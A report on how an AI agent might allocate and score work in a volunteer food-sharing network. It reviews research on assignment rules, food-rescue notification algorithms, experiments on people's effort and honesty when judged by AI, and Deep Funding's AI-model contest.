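The committee can limit the points for cleaning fridges, but the AI agent also rewards people when it decides each week who does which job, even if no points are involved. Suppose the Saturday bakery pick-up is short and the baker thanks whoever comes, while the Thursday round ends on an industrial estate in the dark. If the agent gives the bakery pick-up to the volunteers with the highest scores, that job becomes a prize for scoring well, and people have the same reasons to distort or game the score as if it earned them coffee.

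A task can also be worth having because other people see it or because it teaches something. A volunteer who sits in on a meeting with a supermarket manager learns how to handle the next dispute. Some allocation models try to include such benefits. For example, *Optimising task allocation to balance business goals and worker well-being* (2025) presents a model for teams of financial analysts who investigate possible errors. The model takes account of how interesting each case is, as well as its complexity and priority.

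### Why the same people get the work

Suppose the agent gives each round to the volunteer with the best record. One long-standing volunteer has completed 18 of 20 rounds, or 90%. A newcomer missed their only round because their car broke down, so their record is 0%. The newcomer may be more reliable, but the agent will never assign them another round that could show it.

Limiting how much each person can do partly solves this. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) studies an allocator that has to learn who is good at which tasks. When the best performers reach their limit, the next task goes to somebody else, so the allocator learns about that person too. A limit that a committee introduces to protect its regulars would therefore also give the AI better information. The paper's experiments are simplified, and it leaves open how the assignments would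 change real people's behaviour.

Newcomers also miss the chance to improve when tasks go to veterans. *Intelligent AI Delegation* similarly warns that junior staff will not develop good judgement if AI takes over the tasks they would have learned from. It proposes that allocators assign some tasks for what people will learn from them.

Experienced volunteers get too many requests. According to *Global Rewards in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), food-rescue organisations choose whom to notify based only on the current trip. If nobody claims it, they phone a small group of experienced volunteers, and those who say yes more often get more calls.

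### Four assignment rules

In *The platform belongs to those who work on it!*, Rozas, Saldivar and Zelickson (2021) studied Amara On Demand, a non-profit service that pays more than 900 linguists to subtitle and translate videos. Most tasks there go to whoever claims them first. They interviewed 25 linguists and staff, then held workshops in which six linguists from the Brazilian Portuguese group designed other rules for assigning tasks.

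First come, first served rewards people for being online at the right moment. One linguist had learned to "wake up with my computer right next to me", and people in inconvenient time zones had little chance of getting tasks. Some participants wrote scripts that claimed tasks the moment they appeared, so Amara limited everyone to one task at a time, but the competition continued. The rule can also delay work. A linguist can claim a video on Monday and leave it until Wednesday, while a colleague who would have finished it on Monday has nothing to do.

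The linguists' version of rotation would offer each video to whoever had done the fewest minutes of work that month, and give them 24 business hours to accept. Some of Amara's reviewers already used a spreadsheet to share out their work this way. Rotation removes the race to claim videos, but every refusal causes a delay. One linguist also warned that people promise far more hours than they can work. Rotation can also send a difficult video to someone who isn't ready for it.

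Under a reputation-based rule, linguists would earn points for the quality and amount of their work and for meeting deadlines. Beginners would get short, non-technical videos, and veterans would get long, technical ones. This would make promotion clearer, which several linguists wanted. But a bad first rating could mean less work and therefore less practice, which one participant called a vicious circle. The same participant suggested counting only the latest five or ten videos, which helps only if people with low ratings keep getting videos.

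The fourth rule matches tasks to people's skills or preferences. Some of the six linguists had law degrees, so others suggested sending them the legal videos. One of them objected that they had become linguists because they hadn't liked law much, and that learning about a new subject was sometimes the main attraction of the work. An AI that infers preferences from past assignments could easily make this mistake, because people's past work partly reflects what they were offered.

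| Rule | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Being online and quick | Shuts out people who can't keep checking |
| Rotation | Waiting one's turn | Is slow, and ignores skill |
| Reputation | A good record | Gives newcomers too little practice, and makes the score worth gaming |
| Skills or preferences | Having a clear speciality | Keeps people in the same work, and leaves unpopular tasks over |

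Rozas and colleagues had not yet tested any of the alternatives. Their linguists were also competing for paid work that was often scarce. A volunteer network more often has too few volunteers for its shifts, so the problem is shifts that nobody claims. Letting volunteers claim whatever they like does less harm there, because a person who misses one shift can usually find another.

People also adapt to the rule the operator chooses. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of the Algorithm-Mediated Labor of Online Food Deliverers* (2022) interviewed riders in China whose app could give them eight or nine orders at once at busy times. Some switched off assignment when too many orders came in, and some tried to avoid time-consuming ones. If an allocator kept giving one volunteer the worst rounds because that volunteer never refused, all the volunteers would learn to refuse.

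### Choosing whom to notify

The best evidence on algorithms that spread work among unpaid people comes from volunteer food rescue. The platforms cannot order anyone to make a trip, so they choose whom to ask. In *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* (2020), Shi, Yuan and colleagues studied 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh organization that then had more than 7,000 volunteers. Its app first notified every volunteer within five miles of a new donation. If nobody had claimed the trip after 15 minutes, it notified all available volunteers. If the trip was still unclaimed an hour before the deadline, a human dispatcher started phoning regular volunteers.

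Of 4,574 trips over about 14 months, 672 went unclaimed, and the researchers credited another 77 to the dispatcher's late calls. They used these records to estimate the effects of different timings. They recommended widening the first circle slightly, to 5.5 miles, and having the dispatcher wait until about half an hour before the deadline. This would have cut the dispatcher's interventions by 24% and increased notifications by 2%, or 46 per trip, so each trip was already generating roughly 2,000 notifications. The researchers assumed that volunteers take equally long to respond no matter when a notification arrives, and that 40% of the dispatcher's interventions succeed.

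*A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports that 412 Food Rescue adopted the recommended timings and that they made rescues more efficient. The researchers also built a recommender that notifies the volunteers most likely to take a particular trip. On past data, its selections included the volunteer who took the trip 73% of the time, up from 44% with the previous method. In a randomised trial, the recommender significantly increased the share of trips that volunteers claimed. The trial is stronger evidence than the projections because real volunteers responded to the recommender. But a higher claim rate could still come from relying more on the same people, so the researchers also added a step that varies who gets recommended.

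Manshadi and Rodilitz address the drawback of notifying volunteers in *Online Policies for Efficient Volunteer Crowdsourcing*, which uses data from Food Rescue U.S. A missed trip makes the donor more than 2.5 times as likely to drop out, but each notification uses up some of a volunteer's attention. In their model, a volunteer who gets a notification ignores all others for a period such as a week.

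Suppose a volunteer has a 10% chance of accepting today's trip and an 80% chance of accepting one on Friday. If there is a 50% chance that Friday's trip will need someone, saving the volunteer for Friday gives an expected 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 completed trips, compared with 0.1 from asking today. Asking more people brings diminishing returns. If each person has a 40% chance of accepting, asking one gives a 40% chance of filling the trip, asking two gives 64%, and asking three gives 78%.

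Their policy makes this comparison for each volunteer before deciding whom to notify. They tested it in six-week simulations of three locations with 15 to 20 volunteers each. It clearly beat notifying eligible volunteers at random, which is close to what local managers did. It always did at least as well as picking whoever was most likely to accept today, and significantly better in at least one location. When the researchers tuned these simpler rules, they found that notifying one person worked best.

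That result depends heavily on the assumption that a notified volunteer is out of reach for a week. Managers set that limit, and nobody has measured how quickly volunteers tire of notifications. If most people could tolerate two a week, the policy would be too cautious. The study was also not a field trial. The easiest way for the food network to learn how many messages its 60 volunteers want would be to ask them.

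A platform can send fewer notifications if it lets a volunteer take the same trip every week. *Commitment on Volunteer Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) studies this choice for Food Rescue U.S. A standing arrangement makes each trip more likely to happen, but it leaves fewer open trips for new volunteers to try. If each of the pleasant rounds in the food network has had the same driver for years, newcomers will see only the Thursday round.

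### Sharing notifications between areas

Notifying the volunteers most likely to respond also favours places where volunteers live, which causes the gap between downtown and the outer suburbs in Pittsburgh. Tang and colleagues propose giving each region its own notification quota while keeping the average number of notifications per trip the same.

In an example with invented numbers, five out of six trips start downtown, where each notified volunteer has a 40% chance of accepting. The rest start in a suburb, where the chance is 10%. The platform can notify an average of five people per trip.

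| People notified (downtown / suburb) | Claimed downtown | Claimed in the suburb | Claimed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 5 | 92% | 41% | 84% |
| 4 / 10 | 87% | 65% | 83% |
| 3 / 15 | 78% | 79% | 79% |

The policy in the middle row closes more than half the gap and loses almost no trips, because the fifth person notified downtown was rarely needed. Closing the rest of the gap would lose about four more trips in every hundred. An operator has to decide whether closing it is worth losing those trips, and an algorithm set only to maximise completed trips will not take the gap into account.

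Tang and colleagues' method for finding the quotas did better than random, short-sighted and uniform notification in simulations, and they report similar results on historical food-rescue data. Some simulated volunteers become very hard to re-engage after accepting a trip in certain regions, so the platform can lose many later trips by sending one of them on an unsuitable trip.

When researchers redesigned the matching algorithm at VolunteerMatch, an American website that lists volunteer opportunities, fewer opportunities went unfilled while the number of sign-ups stayed the same (Levitt, 2026, *Using Data Science to Get Food and Volunteers Where They’re Needed Most*). This suggests that spreading people more evenly can have little downside in practice too.

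### Letting people choose from a list

An allocator can also narrow down the options and leave the final choice to the person. Chan, Kyung and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?*, a randomised trial with one of Asia's largest unions of delivery riders. The participants worked for the leading food-delivery app in their market. Kyung describes three groups in a summary with the same title. The algorithm assigned orders to riders in one group, with no say for the riders, while those in another chose an order from a list that the AI recommended, and the third group worked without the AI.

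Riders who chose from a list took longer to deliver than those whose orders the algorithm assigned, but they earned more profit. They also reported feeling more autonomous and more proficient than riders in either of the other groups. Surprisingly, they felt more autonomous than riders with no algorithm, possibly because a short list saves people from searching through many orders under time pressure.

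Kyung gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so an operator can't tell how much a list would slow its own deliveries. The riders were also paid union members, who may already have had strong views about algorithmic control. Volunteers earn no profit to make up for the delay, but autonomy probably matters more to them, given the risk of motivation crowding. The food network could have the agent offer each volunteer three open shifts instead of one. Volunteers may then leave the Thursday round unclaimed until the end, so the committee would still need to rotate it.

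### Separating jobs that are easy and hard to score

An operator also decides which tasks to combine in one job. When the same volunteer handles both shifts and training, rewarding the shifts draws effort away from training, as in the multitasking model. Holmstrom and Milgrom propose dividing the tasks between people, so that one person does the tasks that are easiest to measure under a strong incentive and another does the hardest to measure under a weak one. The strong incentive then can't draw effort away from unmeasured work, because the person who receives it has no unmeasured tasks.

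Suppose two volunteers each have a single pool of effort to divide between shifts and training, and don't mind how they divide it. Each puts in 6 units without points and 9 units if every unit earns 3 points. As before, a unit of shifts is worth 1 to the network and a unit of training is worth 3. The network needs both, so the committee asks volunteers who earn no points to split their effort evenly.

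| Jobs and rewards for the two volunteers | Shifts | Training | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both do both jobs, no points | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Both do both jobs, points for shifts | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| One does shifts for points, the other trains without points | 9 | 6 | 27 |

Dividing the jobs gives the best result here only because an extra hour of work tires the volunteers equally whichever job they spend it on. In the earlier two-job example, a mix of jobs was less tiring than the same amount of a single job. If the work were as tiring here as in that example, two volunteers doing both jobs without points would produce a value of 32, while dividing the jobs would still produce 27. So separating the jobs makes sense only if people don't benefit much from variety.

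Separating tasks also fails when doing one job teaches people how to do the other. In the Python study, maintainers who reported fewer bugs also proposed fewer new features. Similarly, a trainer who no longer drives the rounds will soon be teaching outdated routes. The committee could therefore give fridge cleaning, which has little connection with the other tasks, to a few people who want the reward, and keep rounds, training and talking to shops together in one job.

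The same question arises when dividing work between people and the AI. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe research on how jobs change as AI improves. At first, better AI only makes existing jobs cheaper, but beyond a certain point regrouping tasks into new jobs becomes worthwhile, and the change can be abrupt. An operator could easily regroup tasks by what the AI can do and forget which tasks the old job kept together. Shi and colleagues chose not to automate matching donations to recipients, part of the dispatcher's work at 412 Food Rescue, because it depended on judgement and on relationships built over time.

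### One week under two rules

Suppose the food network has 27 shifts to fill next week. Ten of its 60 volunteers are regulars, who accept 90% of requests. Another 40 help occasionally and accept half. The last ten are newcomers, who can't yet do a round alone, and 40% of them would join someone on one if asked. The agent asks one person at a time for each shift, and an answer takes two hours.

Under the first rule, the agent always asks the person most likely to accept. Under the second, it asks nobody more than once a week, and it invites each newcomer to join a regular's round. These are the average results:

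| | Likeliest person first | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent | 30 | 56 |
| Average time to fill a shift | 2.2 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Shifts per regular | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| People who take part | 10 at most | 31 |
| Newcomers taken along | 0 | 4 |

The first rule is faster and sends fewer messages, so it would look better if judged only on those two measures. But it sends three requests to every regular and none to anyone else. If two regulars quit, the network has to fill more than five shifts a week, compared with about two under rotation, and nobody has been training to replace them.

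The extra delay under rotation hardly matters for a shift a week away, but it does when a café phones at four o'clock with sandwiches that people have to eat that evening. About one in eight of the shifts the agent offers to occasional volunteers would take more than six hours to fill, because three people in a row would decline. The committee could therefore use rotation for the planned rota and have the agent ask the people most likely to accept first for urgent trips. A regular who takes an urgent trip could then skip a turn in the following week's rota.

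The agent would also need to know which rounds suit a beginner. In *Predicting and Presenting Task Difficulty for Crowdsourcing Food Rescue Platforms*, Shi, Zhi and colleagues worked with 412 Food Rescue to predict how difficult a trip will be and show this to volunteers. In a network of 60 people, the regulars already know that the bakery is easier than the supermarket with the locked loading bay. The committee can ask them to mark the easy rounds and have the agent keep some of those open for newcomers each week.

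## Predicting how people respond to being judged by an AI

The committee also has to consider whether volunteers would react differently to a score from an AI than to the same score from a person. Researchers test this by giving everyone the same task and varying who judges it, or who people think is judging it. In some experiments people do less when an AI judges them, in others the judge makes no detectable difference, and in one people accepted much lower pay from an AI without seeming to mind.

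### Writing appeals for a food bank

Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles the food-sharing network, reported in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*. They recruited 2,280 American adults for a ten-minute paid online study, then asked them to spend a few minutes helping an unnamed good cause. The 1,491 who agreed watched a short video about food shortages and wrote a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank.

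The researchers told some of these volunteers that "a group of people" would judge how effective their message was, and told others that an AI would. Some volunteers in each group could earn a cent for each point their message scored out of 100, plus $10 if it was among the 20 best, which a charity would use in a campaign. The AI was GPT-4, which was given the same scoring instructions as the human judges.

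The researchers timed the writing without telling the participants. Unpaid volunteers with human judges wrote for 294 seconds on average. Pay added 42 seconds when people were judging and 26 seconds when the AI was. If pay crowded out any motivation here, it was not enough to cancel the incentive.

The effect of the AI depended on how much people cared about the cause. Before the task, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much the government should prioritize food shortages over other social problems. As planned, Abel and colleagues compared people below and above the median rating of 80. This table shows how much longer or shorter each group wrote than unpaid volunteers with the same level of commitment who were judged by humans.

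| | Less committed | More committed |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, no pay | −36 seconds | +22 seconds |
| Human judges, pay | +30 seconds | +55 seconds |
| AI judge, pay | −10 seconds | +46 seconds |

When an AI rather than a human judged them, less committed people wrote for 36 seconds less without pay and 40 seconds less with pay, a drop of 12 to 14%. The AI judge had no statistically detectable effect on more committed people. Pay raised effort under both kinds of judge but did not narrow the gap between them. Less committed people who could earn money from an AI's score wrote for no longer than those judged by a human without pay.

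A question about government spending is a crude measure of commitment, but people who scored above the median on it also gave 27% more of their bonus to the food bank. Less committed people also spent less time on the optional task of writing hashtags for the campaign. Without pay, they spent 16% less time on it when an AI was judging.

An operator can't use the drop in writing time to predict how much worse the work will be. A separate group of 1,000 people rated the messages, and writing time was only weakly related to quality. An extra 162 seconds went with a rating about 2 points higher out of 100, so a 36-second drop would lower the rating by about half a point. But unpaid messages from less committed people scored 3.5 points lower when an AI was judging, while their paid messages scored no lower.

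### Doubting that an AI can recognise good work

Unpaid volunteers rated human judges' ability to identify the most effective messages at 7.9 out of 10, and the AI's about one point lower. They also thought the AI was less fair and less transparent. Abel and colleagues think volunteers made less effort when the AI was the judge mainly because they doubted its ability, since people have less reason to write a good message if they think the judge can't tell it from an ordinary one.

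Doubt about the AI's ability explains only part of the drop. Among less committed unpaid volunteers, the gap between those with human judges and those with AI judges shrinks by about a quarter, from 41 seconds to 31, after accounting for their views of the judge's ability. Views on fairness and transparency explain even less.

Two other results also suggest that doubts about the AI do not fully explain the drop in effort. The more committed volunteers had much the same doubts but wrote for just as long. And if people made less effort because they expected the AI not to notice it, the gap should have been wider among those who stood to lose money, but it was almost the same. Abel and colleagues accept that being judged by an AI may also reduce motivation directly.

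The researchers tested one remedy by telling some of the unpaid volunteers, truthfully, that the AI had instructions to be "human-like" and to consider how sympathetic, moving and relatable each message was. These volunteers became more likely to expect that emotional language and anecdotes would score well. But they did not think the AI was any fairer or better at its job, and they did not write for longer.

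If anything, they wrote for 16 seconds less than unpaid volunteers with the ordinary AI, though this could be chance. The table's figures for unpaid volunteers judged by AI combine the two groups. With the ordinary AI alone, unpaid volunteers overall wrote for about as long as those with human judges. The wording that the researchers hoped would help may therefore have contributed to the 36-second gap, which makes the unpaid result less certain than it appears in the table.

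People who used AI several times a week thought more highly of its judgement but didn't work harder when it judged them. A week after the task, participants learned whether their message had scored above or below the median, and could write a campaign slogan for no pay. Among the unpaid, those the AI had scored below the median spent about 20% less time on the slogan than those human judges had scored below it, though this estimate is imprecise. For scores above the median, the difference was not significant, but even people whom the AI had rated highly trusted it less than others trusted human judges.

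These volunteers agreed to help before they knew the cause, and they did one small task for a charity they had no previous contact with. Someone who has driven the Thursday round for five years is probably more like the committed half. The committee has more reason to worry about newcomers and people who help once a month, and it could easily miss a change in their behaviour if it looks only at averages. Across all the unpaid volunteers, the AI reduced writing time by only 7 seconds, which was not statistically significant.

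### Accepting lower pay from an AI

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) set up a workplace inside the video game Minecraft. Their 382 workers already played the game and had rated their own skill. Each had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe, which requires gathering materials and building tools in the right order. After each round, a manager rated each worker as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and the rating determined whether the worker's bonus was 0, 20 or 50 cents.

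The researchers randomly assigned each worker one of four kinds of manager: a skilled player, a skilled player who saw an AI's recommendation, an AI that followed rules about how quickly workers should progress, or an AI trained on other people's ratings of gameplay videos. The last row of the table shows what workers would have earned if their ratings of themselves had counted.

| Who gave the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average bonus per round |
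|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents |
| Human with AI advice | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents |
| AI following rules | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents |
| AI trained on video ratings | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents |
| Workers themselves | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents |

The AI that followed rules paid about 40% less than the human managers, but its workers reported about the same motivation and sense of fairness. Workers felt unfairly treated when a human manager rated them lower than they had rated themselves, and well treated when the manager rated them higher. Under this AI, workers' sense of fairness depended much less on the rating. Dong and colleagues suggest that people see less intention behind an algorithm's decision, so a low rating feels less like an insult. They warn that this could allow "silent exploitation".

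Part of the result has a simpler explanation, which is that many workers probably didn't know they were losing money. The AI paid less mainly because it almost never gave the top rating, and it called fewer people beginners than the human managers did. Most workers had rated themselves intermediate, and that was the rating they got. They also couldn't talk to one another or see what a human manager would have paid. Volunteers who compare points every Saturday would find out sooner that they were getting less.

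Workers managed by the other AI reported less fairness and lower motivation. That AI paid about 60% less than the human managers and rated nearly half the performances as beginner level. We can't tell from the experiment whether the workers objected to the size of the pay cut or to how this AI judged them.

*An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals* (Corgnet) found a similar pattern for dismissals. Either a person or an algorithm decided which of two workers to dismiss, and the dismissed workers reacted more negatively when a person had decided. Workers may also respond less to good news from an algorithm. *The impact of process automation on performance* (Strobel, 2025) reports that workers who kept their jobs in Corgnet's experiment generally performed better if a person had chosen them, though the difference was not significant for most tasks.

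But people do not always react less strongly to an AI. For *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) hired 504 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to fill in a 100-question personality test. The workers would get a $1.30 bonus if their manager decided they had taken the test seriously. The manager was either a researcher or an algorithm, and both used the same criteria. About 64% of workers took the test seriously under each manager. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how much they enjoyed the test, how much effort they reported or how free they felt.

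The next day, 363 of the workers came back for the verdict, which the researchers had deliberately reversed for half of them. Careful workers who wrongly lost the bonus thought this was equally unfair whether the algorithm or the researcher had made the decision.

The difference may be that these workers knew the verdict was wrong, because they knew how carefully they had answered. A Minecraft player can't be nearly as sure of deserving "advanced" rather than "intermediate". If that is the reason, people will object to an AI's obvious mistakes but tend to accept a low score when they can't tell what the right score is. In the food network, a volunteer would complain about a missing check-in but might accept a low score for training a newcomer.

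### Helping other people less

A contributor can do the scored work as well as before and still help the community less. *Deployment of Algorithms in Management Tasks Reduces Prosocial Motivation* (Granulo, Caprioli and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies with 3,153 people, in which those managed by algorithms were less inclined to help others. The researchers attribute this to objectification, in which people under algorithmic management come to see others more as things than as people.

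*The Social Cost of Algorithmic Management* (TUM, 2024) includes a field experiment with a German van-rental company. About 1,000 online gig workers wrote advertising slogans, guided and evaluated by either an algorithm or a person. The researchers then asked them for advice to help other people write slogans. Workers managed by the algorithm gave roughly 20% less advice than those managed by a person, and their advice was less useful, though their slogans were about as good.

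The drop in advice doesn't look like multitasking distortion, because the slogans didn't get better. If a food network scored only deliveries, its log would stay the same even as regulars became less willing to explain the route to newcomers.

In a further study, people read about a workplace where a manager used an algorithm either to evaluate workers or to plan their schedules. Only the evaluation algorithm reduced participants' willingness to help. Reactions to an imagined workplace are weaker evidence than the slogans, but they suggest that an AI that fills the committee's rota would do less harm than one that scores its volunteers.

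In that study, keeping a human manager in charge didn't remove the effect. Regular contact with colleagues might, according to TUM, because a survey of transport and logistics workers linked it to workers staying willing to help, though the survey can't establish that the contact was the cause. Volunteers who sort vegetables together in the church hall already have such contact, but those who drive alone may not.

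People may also change how they do the scored work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people produced more when an AI was judging, but the quality was lower for a given amount of output. They also used more outside tools, including language models, but this did not seem to explain the other differences. Perhaps people expect an AI to reward volume, much as job applicants expect it to value analysis. An operator who uses an AI judge might then get longer but less useful shift notes.

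### Lying to a machine

Many scores rely on contributors to report what they have done. In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) ran two experiments with 848 participants to test whether people report less honestly to machines. In the first, people tossed a coin ten times at home and earned two Swiss francs (about $2) for each toss they reported as a win. Nobody could check the tosses, so no individual risked getting caught.

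An honest group would report wins on about half of its tosses. The excess over half gives an estimate of how many losing tosses people reported as wins.

| How people reported | Tosses reported as wins | Losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| Phone call with a person | 54% | 8% |
| Text chat with a person | 56% | 12% |
| Automated phone system | 60% | 20% |
| Online form | 62% | 23% |

People cheated about three times as much on the form as on the phone to a person. The automated system used recordings of the experimenters' own voices, but this made little difference. People seem to have been kept honest by the thought that somebody was listening and might think badly of them. Those reporting to a machine were almost three times as likely as those reporting to a person to claim eight or more wins, a total that would look suspicious, but about equally likely to claim six or seven.

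In the second experiment, people could choose between the call and the form. About half chose each, but those who had reported more wins in an earlier round were more likely to choose the form. An operator who lets volunteers report by app or by phone can therefore expect the app reports to be less honest on average.

The result changes when lies can be detected. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) describes an experiment in which people reported a random draw that determined their earnings, knowing that either a person or a machine might check the report and impose a penalty. When people were told how the checks worked, they cheated about equally under both. When the process was unclear, they cheated more under the machine, and tended either to tell the truth or to claim the maximum rather than exaggerate slightly.

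The food network's check-in app is more like the online form than the phone call. A volunteer who would be embarrassed to tell a committee member that they had cleaned a fridge when it was still dirty may find it easier to tap a button. If the committee doesn't want to take phone calls, it can at least explain how the AI checks the claims.

### Why the experiments disagree

The kind of task probably explains some of the disagreement. People tend to trust an AI more with counting and planning than with judging feelings. UCLA Anderson Review describes an experiment in an Alibaba warehouse where some workers were led to believe that an algorithm set their workload and others that a manager did. The first group felt more fairly treated and was about 15.6% more productive. The experiment had only 50 workers, so that figure is very uncertain, but its direction fits the finding that algorithms do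 less harm when they schedule work than when they evaluate it.

The volunteers may have doubted the AI because it is much harder to judge by counting whether an appeal for a food bank is moving than to judge progress towards a pickaxe. But the task can't be the whole explanation, because the Mechanical Turk workers behaved the same under either manager, even though people also doubt that an AI can judge whether someone has taken a personality test seriously.

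That study may have missed small changes because it classed each worker only as serious or not, whereas Abel and colleagues measured time in seconds. Someone who spent 12% less time thinking about the questions would still count as serious.

Whether people are paid may matter less than whether they can cut back without consequences. In the food-bank experiment, the AI reduced the effort of less committed people about equally with and without pay. The gig workers were paid for their slogans but not for their advice, and only the advice suffered. Volunteers can cut back on most of what they do without consequences.

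Expectations are another likely reason. Dong and colleagues also surveyed 488 people in the UK, and 66% disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice as many as disapproved of AI assistants. They argue that such surveys exaggerate the trouble to come, because people overestimate how strongly and how long a change will upset them, have mostly read bad news about AI managers, and may report how they feel now rather than how they would feel after a month. Studies of firms that already use AI managers can understate the trouble, because workers who disliked being managed by AI may have left and those who stayed may fear for their jobs.

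The food-bank volunteers wrote their messages before the AI had judged anything, so their shorter writing times reflect what they expected of it. The Minecraft workers had three rounds to get used to their AI. But experience doesn't always improve people's opinion of an AI, since the food-bank volunteers still distrusted theirs after receiving their results.

People's expectations can also be wrong. Strobel gave each of 254 workers 120 points and let them decide how many to pass to a manager, as a stand-in for effort. In one version, the manager saw the number before deciding whether to award a bonus. In the other, the manager set a minimum in advance and a computer applied it. Workers passed on about 11 points fewer in the automated version. They also expected the minimum to be about 11 points lower, but managers required much the same minimum in both.

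The manager was bound by a rule set in advance, and no AI was involved. People who seem to be reacting to AI may therefore be reacting partly to fixed rules, or to their guesses about those rules. An operator can correct those guesses by telling people what earns a reward.

The experiments also measured different things. In the Minecraft study, "motivation" meant workers' answers to questions about enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice. The food-bank study measured how long people worked. A person can put less effort into the work without feeling angry at the AI. In Strobel's experiment, workers thought the automated process was about as fair as the other one (81% and 84% called them fair), but they put in less effort under the automated one. An operator who only asked workers whether they felt fairly treated would have missed that drop.

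None of these experiments followed a real community for months, so any prediction for the food network is tentative. Regulars will probably carry on much as before. People with weaker ties will probably do a little less of the work that nobody checks, and few of them are likely to say they are doing less.

### Why complaints understate the harm

When a committee member draws up an unfair rota, people grumble, and the committee hears about it. If people react less to an unfair AI than to an unfair person, an operator who relies on complaints will underestimate how often the AI treats people badly:

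complaints = unfair scores × share of the affected people who complain

Suppose a committee member gives 10 unfair scores in a season and half of the people affected complain, so the committee receives five complaints. The committee then hands the scoring to an AI, which gives 20 unfair scores, but only a fifth of the people affected complain. The committee now receives four complaints and may conclude that scoring has become fairer, although the number of unfair scores has doubled.

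These shares are invented, and none of the experiments above counted complaints. The Mechanical Turk result suggests that people may be just as ready to object to an AI's mistake when they are sure the AI is wrong. Errors are more likely to stay hidden in scores that nobody can easily check, such as consistently low marks for volunteers who write short notes. Those volunteers may conclude that they aren't very good at the job.

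Even people who feel wronged may not speak up. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), an interview study of workers who use AI or take direction from it, found that those managed by AI tended to presume its decisions were correct. They also had fewer conversations with human managers, and so fewer chances to raise a concern or ask for an exception. One worker missed the connection with managers and other workers "because there is so much less interaction". If an AI assigns shifts, a volunteer who used to mention a bad shift while collecting the keys may not think it worth writing to the committee about.

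Having a person deliver the scores could help. In the Minecraft study, when human managers gave the ratings after seeing the AI's recommendation, workers again minded a rating below their own estimate. That would be less comfortable for the committee, but it would hear about more of the AI's mistakes. Granulo and colleagues found that people's willingness to help each other fell even when managers and algorithms worked together, so this arrangement might not make volunteers more helpful to one another.

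The committee also needs to look for unfair scores without waiting for anyone to object. If it knows roughly how often volunteers objected to the old rota, it can compare that with how often they object to the AI's scores. If objections suddenly stop after the AI takes over, that is a reason to check some scores by hand.

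## Checking the AI's scores against human judgement

To look for unfair scores, the committee needs people to judge some of the same work. Firms relied on such judgements long before they had AI, and what they learned also applies to the people who check an AI.

### Supervisors' opinions and their faults

Many firms base part of workers' pay on a supervisor's opinion, which economists call subjective evaluation. A supervisor may know that a driver delivered little in March because a shop closed, or because the driver spent two weeks training someone. A formula can allow for this only if its author anticipated it. Supervisors can also discount a number that looks inflated. The drawback, as in Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's model, is that workers have to trust the firm to keep its promises.

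Supervisors also tend to be lenient, giving nearly everyone good marks, because a low mark can start a quarrel and a generous one usually does the supervisor no harm. But if four-fifths of the staff are "excellent", the marks no longer help anyone decide who should get a reward. Favouritism, or giving higher marks to people the supervisor likes, is harder to spot because there is often no record to compare the marks with.

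Influence-seeking is the effort people put into winning over whoever judges them. It wastes time even when it doesn't change the judgement. If each of the food network's 60 volunteers spends half an hour a week trying to get the committee's attention, the network loses 30 hours a week, and the ranking may be the same as if nobody had tried.

An AI has no friends among the volunteers it scores and doesn't have to face them afterwards, although they can still try to influence it through what they write. The people who check its scores can bring back favouritism and leniency. A committee member who looks up only friends' scores and raises them makes the scheme less fair. The committee can reduce this risk by choosing cases at random and hiding names where possible. It can also ask checkers which of two volunteers did more, instead of asking for marks, so that they can't put both at the top.

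### Deep Funding's contest

Deep Funding uses such comparisons to divide money among the software projects behind Ethereum, a blockchain that runs programs as well as a currency. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, conceived the scheme and put up the first $250,000. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) sets out the original design:

1. The organisers map which projects rely on which others. Ethereum's map had about 40,000 links.
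2. Anyone can enter an AI model that gives each link a weight, meaning the share of credit that one project owes another.
3. Human jurors judge a random sample of the links by comparing two projects at a time.
4. The organisers score each model by how well its weights match the jurors' answers.
5. The winning model's weights, or a blend of the best models' weights, divide the money across the whole map.

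The $250,000 was to be split into $170,000 for projects, $40,000 for the best model and $40,000 for models with open code, so almost a third was for building the allocator. With a model to score the links, jurors have to judge only a sample of the 40,000. The design assumes that a model which does well on the sample does about as well on the rest.

A trial in late 2025 covered 45 repositories, the online folders where projects keep their code. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, an update on the scheme's next round, the contest drew 30 entries, and the winning model's weights determined how the money was divided. The organisers used 407 of the jurors' comparisons for training and the public leaderboard, and kept others private for the final ranking so that a model couldn't win by memorising the answers.

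### The move to prediction markets

In a contest, one person can enter twenty slightly different models in the hope that one comes first, and every entrant has to weigh every project, even those they know nothing about. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, proposes a prediction market instead, where people bet on what the jurors will decide.

One market covers originality, the share of credit a project deserves for its own work rather than for the software it builds on. If the jurors judge a project 80% original, an "up" token for it pays 80 cents. Traders who expect that verdict will buy the token at 70 cents and push its price toward 80 cents, so the price is a forecast of the jury's answer.

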